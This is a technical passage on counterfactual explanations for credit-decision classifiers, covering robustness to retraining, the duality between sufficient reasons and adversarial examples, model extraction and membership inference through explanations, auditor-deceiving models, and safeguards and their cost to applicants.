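A counterfactual that withstands errors in the input may not withstand changes in the model. Maragno and colleagues illustrate this with an example, but its published numbers contain a sign error, so the example here is slightly different. A model ignores x₁ and approves anyone whose x₂ is at least 1. For a person at (20, 0), the closest counterfactual that withstands errors of 0.1 is (20, 1.1). If retraining gives x₁ a weight of −0.01, the score at that point becomes −0.2 + 1.1 − 1 = −0.1, and the new model rejects her.

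Jiang and colleagues generated counterfactuals for 50 people per dataset and tested them on 20 retrained networks, ten with additional training data and ten with 1% less. The table compares the results with those of Wachter and colleagues' gradient search.

| Dataset | Wachter: still valid | Wachter: L1 distance | Jiang: still valid | Jiang: L1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 89% | 0.175 | 100% | 0.046 |
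| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 57% | 0.170 | 100% | 0.039 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 84% | 0.148 | 100% | 0.058 |
| Home loans | 49% | 0.045 | 100% | 0.057 |

Requiring robustness can't reduce the minimum distance. The robust answers are closer on three datasets only because the gradient search stopped far from the minimum. On the home-loan data, where the gradient search came closer to the minimum, the robust answers were 27% further away than its answers. That figure is only a rough guide to how much distance robustness adds, because the true minimum is unknown and Jiang and colleagues also required the answers to stay near the data. Without that requirement, a robust version of Mohammadi and colleagues' exact search reached a distance of 0.044 on the same data, also with 100% validity, but its answers were clear outliers.

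The proof covers only weight changes up to δ, and retraining can change weights by more. The 100% is therefore an experimental result, and the researchers had tuned every method to score well on that measure.

Random forests have no weights to shift in this way, since retraining can give a tree entirely different tests. A forest can change even when the data stay the same, because its training is partly random. In *Don't Explain Noise*, Forel, Parmentier and Vidal (2022) therefore ask how likely a counterfactual is to remain valid after retraining. Ordinary counterfactuals remained valid less than half the time on most datasets, and only 20% of the time on some problems with many features. Their method uses the individual models in the ensemble to search for robust counterfactuals, and they proved guarantees for ensembles of convex models.

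Survival can fall below half in a simplified forest of 100 trees, where approval takes at least 51 votes and each newly trained tree approves a given input with probability p, independently of the others.

| p | Chance that a new forest approves |
|---|---|
| 45% | 13% |
| 50% | 46% |
| 60% | 97% |

A search for the nearest counterfactual tends to find inputs where unusually many of the current trees happen to vote for approval. At such an input, p may well be below 50% even though the current forest approves it. A bank can reduce the problem by requiring clearly more than 51 votes, but the change to the input will then be larger.

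### From attacks to sufficient reasons

Attacks can also help to find sufficient reasons, another kind of explanation. A sufficient reason is a set of feature values, all of them needed, that guarantees the decision whatever the other features are. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva proved in *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2019) that sufficient reasons and adversarial examples determine each other.

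They define a counterexample to a decision as a minimal set of feature values that guarantees a different class. They prove that every sufficient reason conflicts with every counterexample, meaning that the two contain different values for at least one feature. If they didn't conflict, an input could have all the values in both sets, and the model would have to assign it to two classes.

In this example, a model approves anyone who has a steady job and either a guarantor or savings. Two sets of values are each sufficient for rejection, and there are two counterexamples. Each cell shows where one of these sets conflicts with one of the counterexamples.

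| Sufficient for rejection | Counterexample: job and guarantor | Counterexample: job and savings |
|---|---|---|
| no job | job | job |
| no guarantor and no savings | guarantor | savings |

This relation is a form of hitting-set duality. A hitting set contains at least one element from every set in a collection, and it is minimal if removing any element would make it miss at least one of those sets. Here, the sufficient reasons are exactly the minimal sets of values that conflict with every counterexample, and the reverse also holds. A complete list of either is therefore enough to work out the other.

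The nearest adversarial example is the listed counterexample closest to x, with all remaining values copied from x. An applicant with none of the three assets must make two changes, while one who already has a job needs only a guarantor or savings. Ignatiev and colleagues define an adversarial example as the closest input with a different prediction, whether or not that prediction is wrong, so their result applies equally to counterfactuals.

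These lists describe the model as a whole. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) distinguishes this result from a later one about a single input, where the sets contain only that input's features. For the applicant with a job, the only sufficient reason for rejection is that she has neither a guarantor nor savings. The minimal sets of features that could change the decision are {guarantor} and {savings}. An example in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) follows the same pattern, with one three-feature reason and three possible single-feature changes that correspond to it.

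### Finding the reasons

Ignatiev and colleagues' algorithm resembles the loop for robust counterfactuals. It proposes the smallest set of values that conflicts with all counterexamples found so far, and a solver looks for an input that has those values but gets another class. For the loan model, the steps could be:

1. The first proposal is the empty set. The solver finds an approved applicant with all three assets, and the algorithm reduces this to the counterexample "job and guarantor".
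2. The next proposal is "no job". The solver proves that the model rejects everyone without a job, so this is a sufficient reason.
3. The next proposal is "no guarantor". The solver finds an approved applicant with a job and savings, which gives the second counterexample.
4. The next proposal is "no guarantor and no savings". The solver proves that this is sufficient too, and no proposals remain.

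They tested the algorithm on ReLU networks that distinguish the digits 5 and 6, using Fischetti and Jo's mixed-integer encoding. To keep the lists short, they made every pixel black or white and let only a small patch vary, with 20 pixels for an image of a 5 and 7 for an image of a 6. For the 5, the algorithm found 20 sufficient reasons of one pixel each and one counterexample of all 20 pixels. For the 6, it found 7 such reasons and one counterexample of all 7 pixels. Keeping any one of these pixels at the right colour guarantees the decision, so an attacker has to set all of them to the opposite colour.

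The experiment illustrates the theorem but provides little evidence about larger problems, where both lists can grow exponentially. The altered 5 also may not be a real attack. The researchers chose the patches because their pixels should distinguish a 5 from a 6, so the new image may really show a 6. It would then be a counterfactual but not an adversarial example by Freiesleben's definition.

*Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) reports that collecting class-changing inputs and computing their hitting set often takes less time than searching directly for the smallest sufficient reason. *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (2021) speeds up this indirect method for language classifiers by generating batches of sparse attacks. Sparse attacks help because every sufficient reason for the input's class must include at least one of the words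 an attack changes, so an attack that changes only one word identifies a word that every sufficient reason must include.

*Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (2024) explains that the duality also holds within a distance budget. If a verifier proves that no adversarial example exists within the budget, the minimal hitting set is empty. The empty set is then a sufficient reason, because no feature has to keep its exact value for the decision to stand.

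### What does not carry over

It is useful for a rejected applicant to know that a verifier has ruled out any action that would reverse the decision, but an action the verifier does find may not be useful advice. Kothari and colleagues' solver stops at the first action that works, which may demand far more of the applicant than necessary. The budget check on a neural network described earlier also returns any input that works, rather than the nearest. In both cases, the bank needs a further search before it can give advice.

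Gradient attacks work poorly on the models that banks often use for tabular data. Tree ensembles have no gradient to follow, so robust explanation methods built on gradients don't work on them. Maragno and colleagues name two such methods, the one they compared with their own and another by Pawelczyk and colleagues. The substitute score that Maragno and colleagues use for trees does have a gradient, but it only helps the solver find perturbations, and the solver still searches by mixed-integer optimisation.

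Worst-case reasoning also suits attacks better than accidents, because an attacker will look for the one disturbance that breaks a model, whereas a pay rise falls short by chance. In the income example, the applicant has to earn an extra £7,000 a year for full protection, partly to avoid a narrow gap that she probably wouldn't have landed in anyway. Pawelczyk and colleagues' method instead limits the probability that random errors undo the change, which may suit her better if she can accept a small risk.

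Unlike a defender facing an attacker, a bank can also promise to approve anyone who follows its advice, whatever the retrained model predicts. Jiang and colleagues point out that a bank may be legally liable if its advice stops working. Such a promise would move the risk of retraining from the applicant to the bank, which decides when to retrain.

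## What do counterfactual explanations give to attackers and defenders?

When a bank tells a rejected applicant the smallest change that would have got her the loan, it also gives her a point on the model's decision boundary, because any smaller change would have left the decision the same. Someone who collects enough of these points can build a copy of the model, a process security researchers call model extraction. A competitor might want the copy to save the cost of training a model. An attacker can run an exact solver on the copy to look for evasions without sending the bank any suspicious applications.

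### Copying a linear model

*Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many counterfactuals an attacker needs to recover a linear classifier exactly. One is enough under the L2 norm, because the shortest path to the boundary is perpendicular to it, so the change is a multiple of the weights.

In the earlier linear example, the weights were (0.6, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) and the smallest L2 change was (1.44, 0.72, 0.48, 0.24), which is 2.4 times the weights. Someone who sees only the change can tell that feature 1 counts twice as much as feature 2 and six times as much as feature 4. The changed input lies on the boundary, which gives the threshold. The scale of the weights remains unknown, but it doesn't matter, because doubling all the weights and the threshold leaves every decision the same.

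The other distances reveal less. The smallest L1 change was (2, 0, 0, 0), which shows only that no other feature has a larger weight. The smallest L∞ change, (1, 1, 1, 1), shows only that no weight is negative. The attacker then has to ask about several inputs. Under L1, they could submit the original input and three variants, each with one other feature raised by 1:

| Input submitted | Rise needed in feature 1 | Reduction |
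|---|---|---|
| original | 2.00 | – |
| feature 2 raised by 1 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| feature 3 raised by 1 | 1.67 | 0.33 |
| feature 4 raised by 1 | 1.83 | 0.17 |

Each reduction equals that feature's weight divided by the weight of feature 1, so four answers determine the whole boundary. Varying feature 1 instead would be useless, because every answer would be the same point. Otto and colleagues prove that p + 1 counterfactuals are enough for p features under L1 or L∞, unless the first input lies on the boundary. In the worst case, their method needs 2p − 1.

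Robust counterfactuals, which keep a margin from the boundary, add little protection. With them, the attacker also needs the model's decision on each input, to know which side of the boundary the margin is on. Otto and colleagues count this as an additional layer of privacy, but an applicant who receives an explanation already knows that the bank rejected her. Their proofs also assume that the attacker knows the margin's width, so a bank could hide the exact threshold by keeping the width secret.

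An attacker who can't choose the inputs can still learn from sources such as letters shared by rejected applicants. Otto and colleagues consider every linear model that is consistent with the known decisions and find the highest score any of them gives a new application. If that score is too low for approval, the real model must reject the application. With a single feature, a rejection at £30,000 and an approval at £45,000 imply approval at every income above £45,000.

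These results assume exact counterfactuals, continuous features and no restrictions on what may change. If the bank holds age fixed, an L2 counterfactual doesn't reveal the weight of age. An attacker who can submit invented applications could still find that weight by varying the age in them.

### Copying trees and forests

*From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) shows how to copy a tree ensemble exactly. The attacker requests the nearest counterfactual to the centre of the input space and divides the space at the value where the decision flipped. The attacker then repeats this in each part, requesting only counterfactuals within that part. If none exists, the whole part has one class.

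Suppose a model approves incomes of £45,000 or more, and incomes range from zero to £100,000. The attacker's first query, at £50,000, finds the boundary at £45,000. One query in the middle of each side then shows that neither side contains another boundary, so the attacker can copy the model with three queries. This works only if the service can prove that no counterfactual exists within a side. If a heuristic search missed one, the attacker would assign a single class to a side that contains both.

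Khouna and colleagues compared the attack with an ideal attacker who already knows the model and only has to confirm it. With two features and ten tested values for each, the attack needs at most 5.9 times as many queries as the ideal attacker. With ten such features, their formula gives a maximum factor of about 258 million. They proved that no method that repeatedly divides the input space can guarantee a smaller factor.

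Real models were much easier to copy. For single decision trees, the attack needed orders of magnitude fewer queries than the only earlier exact attack. For random forests, the number of queries grew more slowly than the number of nodes, because many of the trees' tests are redundant. But the forest experiments used only the COMPAS data, which has five features, none of them continuous. The attack also needs a service that lets the user restrict the search to a chosen region. A bank that explains each decision once would not offer this, but one that lets customers set limits on every feature might.

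An attacker who wants only an approximate copy of a model needs less than one who wants an exact copy. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 studies of attacks that use explanations. In one of them, Ulrich Aïvodji and colleagues trained a substitute model on 1,000 queries and their counterfactuals. The substitute agreed with the original on about 93% of cases in census income data, although the attackers knew only how each feature was distributed separately.

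Counterfactuals can also reveal who was in the training data. A model may place its boundary further from people it was trained on, so an unusually distant counterfactual is a sign of membership. Oksuz and colleagues describe an attack that identified 5.1% of the members in one test on home-loan data while wrongly flagging 1% of the non-members. In several tests on census and diabetes data, it did little better than chance. In *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks*, Babaei and Wang (2026) inferred membership from a collection of counterfactuals without access to the model.

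### Finding and repairing weaknesses

The bank can search for the same weaknesses before an attacker does. If the nearest counterfactual for a rejected applicant is "own two pets", the model has learned something it shouldn't have. The bank can then copy past applications, change the number of pets, keep the outcomes the same, and add the copies to the training data. It can't do this with every counterfactual. An applicant who earns £45,000 instead of £30,000 may be more likely to repay, so keeping her outcome the same could train the model on a wrong outcome.

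*Counterfactual Training* automates part of this for neural networks. During training, a gradient search finds counterfactuals, and the network learns to associate the wanted class more strongly with real examples than with these counterfactuals. This discourages unrealistic shortcuts. The network also learns to keep the original class for inputs from early in each search, when no feature has changed much. If a feature such as age can't change, the method ignores differences in that feature, so the network relies more on the others.

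The table shows the effect on five real datasets, compared with ordinary training. Implausibility is the average distance from the counterfactuals to real examples of the wanted class. Cost is the distance from the counterfactuals to the original input when some features are fixed. The fixed features are an age variable in the tabular datasets and the top and bottom rows of pixels in the digit images.

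| Dataset | Change in implausibility | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|
| Give Me Some Credit | −11% | −66% |
| California housing | −11% | −44% |
| Census income | no clear effect | no clear effect |
| Credit-card default | −10% | +18% |
| Handwritten digits | −6% | +35% |

The trained networks also resisted attacks better on all the datasets. However, the comparison was with ordinary training, so it doesn't show that the method protects better than adversarial training. The reason given for the lower costs is also incomplete. On Give Me Some Credit, where costs fell most, the network became more sensitive to age, the feature the method was supposed to make less important.

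### Models that deceive an auditor

Auditors can use counterfactuals to check whether, for example, rejected men and women need equally large changes to be approved. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) trained models to pass this check even though one group has much easier recourse.

The trick works because gradient search can stop at a local minimum. Slack and colleagues trained each network together with a small shift to the input. The search ends at a distant counterfactual when it starts from a person's real data, whichever group the person belongs to, but at a much closer one when it starts from the shifted data. In one example on German credit data, the shift changed a man's age by half a year. A dishonest lender could apply the shift only to the applicants it wanted to favour.

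The table gives average costs on data about violent crime in US communities. Mostly Black communities are the protected group, and someone who wants to favour the other communities takes the lender's role.

| Search method | Protected group | Other group | Other group, shifted | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | 35.7 | 35.3 | 1.8 | 20.1 times |
| Same, with a sparsity penalty | 54.2 | 52.1 | 22.6 | 2.3 times |
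| Guided by typical examples | 22.4 | 22.7 | 8.5 | 2.6 times |
| DiCE | 49.6 | 42.6 | 9.6 | 4.5 times |

The manipulated models were 77.9% to 81.1% accurate, compared with 81.2% for an unmodified one, so their accuracy would not have revealed the manipulation. On the German credit data, the shift reduced the distance to the counterfactuals by a factor of 1.8 to 2.2.

Starting the search from a randomly perturbed input was the best defence tested. With this defence, the reduction for Wachter and colleagues' method fell from 20.1 times to 1.2 times, and the model trained to deceive this search was only 75.3% accurate. Searching over fewer features and using smaller networks also helped, but the smaller networks were less accurate.

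Slack and colleagues call for explanations with optimality guarantees, which would defeat this trick. The nearby counterfactuals exist whether or not a gradient search finds them. With Wachter and colleagues' method, they lie an average of 1.8 from the real inputs, so an exact solver would report an average distance of at most 1.8 for the favoured group instead of 35.3. It might also find much closer counterfactuals for the protected group, which the experiment did not measure. But the mixed-integer encodings described earlier work only for ReLU units, so they do not apply to the networks in the experiment, which had four layers of 200 units with a smooth activation function.

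### The conflict between robustness and recourse

A defender wants the nearest input of another class to be far away, while a rejected applicant wants it to be near. These goals conflict if both measure distance in the same way. If a model still rejects an applicant after every change smaller than ε, any recourse requires a change of at least ε.

Suppose that past borrowers who defaulted earned up to £30,000, and those who repaid earned at least £40,000. Thresholds of £31,000 and £35,000 both separate the two groups. Adversarial training would favour £35,000, because misclassifying any past borrower would then require changing their income by at least £5,000. But an applicant who earns £30,000 would then need a rise of £5,000 to be approved, instead of £1,000.

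Krishna, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2023), in *On the Trade-offs between Adversarial Robustness and Actionable Explanations*, studied this effect in theory and in experiments. For linear models, they first bound the difference between the weights after ordinary and adversarial training by a number Δ, which grows with the attack budget ε and with the number of features. They then show that the recourse cost under ordinary training exceeds the cost under adversarial training by at most

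λ(2‖w‖ + Δ) / (‖w‖(‖w‖ − Δ)),

where w is the ordinary model's weights and λ is the weight on distance in Wachter and colleagues' search. This bound doesn't establish that adversarial training makes recourse more expensive, since it limits only how much cheaper recourse could become. It is also loose. When Δ is zero and the two models are identical, it still allows a difference of 2λ/‖w‖.

In experiments, Krishna and colleagues trained logistic regression models and neural networks on German credit, census income and COMPAS data, with budgets from 0 to 0.3. As the budget increased, recourse required larger changes, and using larger networks did not reduce the difference. The share of people for whom the search found a working change also fell, averaging zero for budgets above 0.2.

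Recourse may still have existed despite that last result, because the searches had limited resources and may have stopped before reaching changes that had moved further away. An exact solver could have distinguished recourse that required large changes from no recourse at all. But the difference may not matter much to a person who depends on a limited search.

### Robustness only where the true label stays the same

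Hardy, Yetukuri and Liu (2023), in *Adaptive Adversarial Training Does Not Increase Recourse Costs*, reply that recourse should truly move the applicant towards the wanted class. If a change fools the model without making her more likely to repay, following it puts both her and the lender at financial risk, so she is no worse off without such easy recourse.

This suggests a narrower robustness requirement. Let y(x′) again be the true label of the changed input. A correctly rejected applicant should stay rejected after small changes that leave y unchanged, but small changes that alter y should get her approved. No changed input falls under both requirements, so a model can meet both. The loan model's decision would not depend on the number of pets but would still depend on income. If the bank rejects an applicant who would already have repaid, it should correct its mistake, and the model should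 approve her without any change to her input.

Ordinary adversarial training doesn't make this distinction, because it protects every input within the budget. Hardy and colleagues therefore tested methods that give each training example its own budget. In one, the budget grows when an attack on that example fails and shrinks when one succeeds. Applicants close to the other class can then keep their easy recourse. Hardy and colleagues found that these methods made models more robust with little effect on how difficult recourse was. But a budget also shrinks when an attack succeeds through an irrelevant feature, so this method only approximates the narrower demand.

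*Counterfactual Training* also suggests that the conflict can sometimes be avoided. Its networks became more robust on every dataset. Recourse required smaller changes on Give Me Some Credit and California housing, but larger ones on credit-card default. A related method by Alexis Ross, Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani reverses adversarial training by making a model easy to move towards approval, but only through features that people can change.

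The conflict remains when an applicant lies about a relevant feature, because an invented pay rise produces the same application as a real one. Better training can't separate the two, so the bank has to check her income.

### What safeguards cost the applicant

Choosing L1 instead of L2 is a simple way to make a linear model harder to copy. The applicant gets a shorter list of changes, which is often easier to use, and the attacker needs several answers instead of one. The protection is modest, since 21 answers are enough to copy a model with 20 features.

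A bank can also give coarser answers. With a mixed-integer solver, it can require the recommended income to be a multiple of £10,000 by writing x′ = 10,000k, where k is a whole number. The bank then tells the applicant whose true target is £45,000 to aim for £50,000. The advice still works, and an attacker learns only that the threshold is above £40,000 and at most £50,000. But the applicant may spend another year working towards an extra £5,000 that she doesn't need, or give up.

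Coarser answers don't stop every attack either. In Khouna and colleagues' experiments, substitute models trained on DiCE's inexact counterfactuals copied the target model better than those trained on OCEAN's optimal ones. DiCE's counterfactuals were more varied and did not all lie next to the boundary. Offering fewer alternatives would make copying harder, but an applicant might lose the only option she could carry out.

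Limits on the number of queries barely restrict most applicants, because they need only a few explanations. They would be more restrictive for someone who wants to compare several plans, or an organisation that wants to test the model for discrimination. Oksuz and colleagues point out that an attacker can spread queries over many identities, and that an attack with few queries can look like normal use. A limit also has no effect on counterfactuals that applicants have already shared, and Babaei and Wang's attack needs only these.

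Privacy noise harms applicants more directly. Suppose the bank adds a random amount between −0.2 and 0.2 to the recommended rise of 2.0 in the L1 example. Half of the answers would then be too small to get the applicant approved. To make every answer work, the bank has to add the noise to 2.2 instead, so it may recommend a rise of anything from 2.0 to 2.4. An attacker who can repeat the query can average out the noise.

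Formal methods use differential privacy, which adds enough randomness that no single person's record greatly influences the result. Oksuz and colleagues report that a differentially private counterfactual generator reduced model copying almost to the level seen without counterfactuals, while the counterfactuals remained somewhat useful as advice. Applying differential privacy during model training instead protects the people in the training data but doesn't prevent the model from being copied. It can also shift the decision boundary and make recourse harder to carry out. *Explanations Leak* (2026) found that such training doesn't necessarily make explanations worse, so the effect has to be measured for each model.

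Refusing to give counterfactuals would hurt the applicant most, since she would lose both the advice and a way to contest the decision. It would not fully protect the bank, because attackers can copy models without counterfactuals. *Cutpurse* (2026), for example, describes an attack on models for tabular data that uses other kinds of explanation.

None of these safeguards stops an applicant from lying about the one change the bank recommended. Asking for a payslip does, and an honest applicant only has to do some paperwork. The bank can't justify asking for proof of pets in the same way, so it should remove pets from the model.
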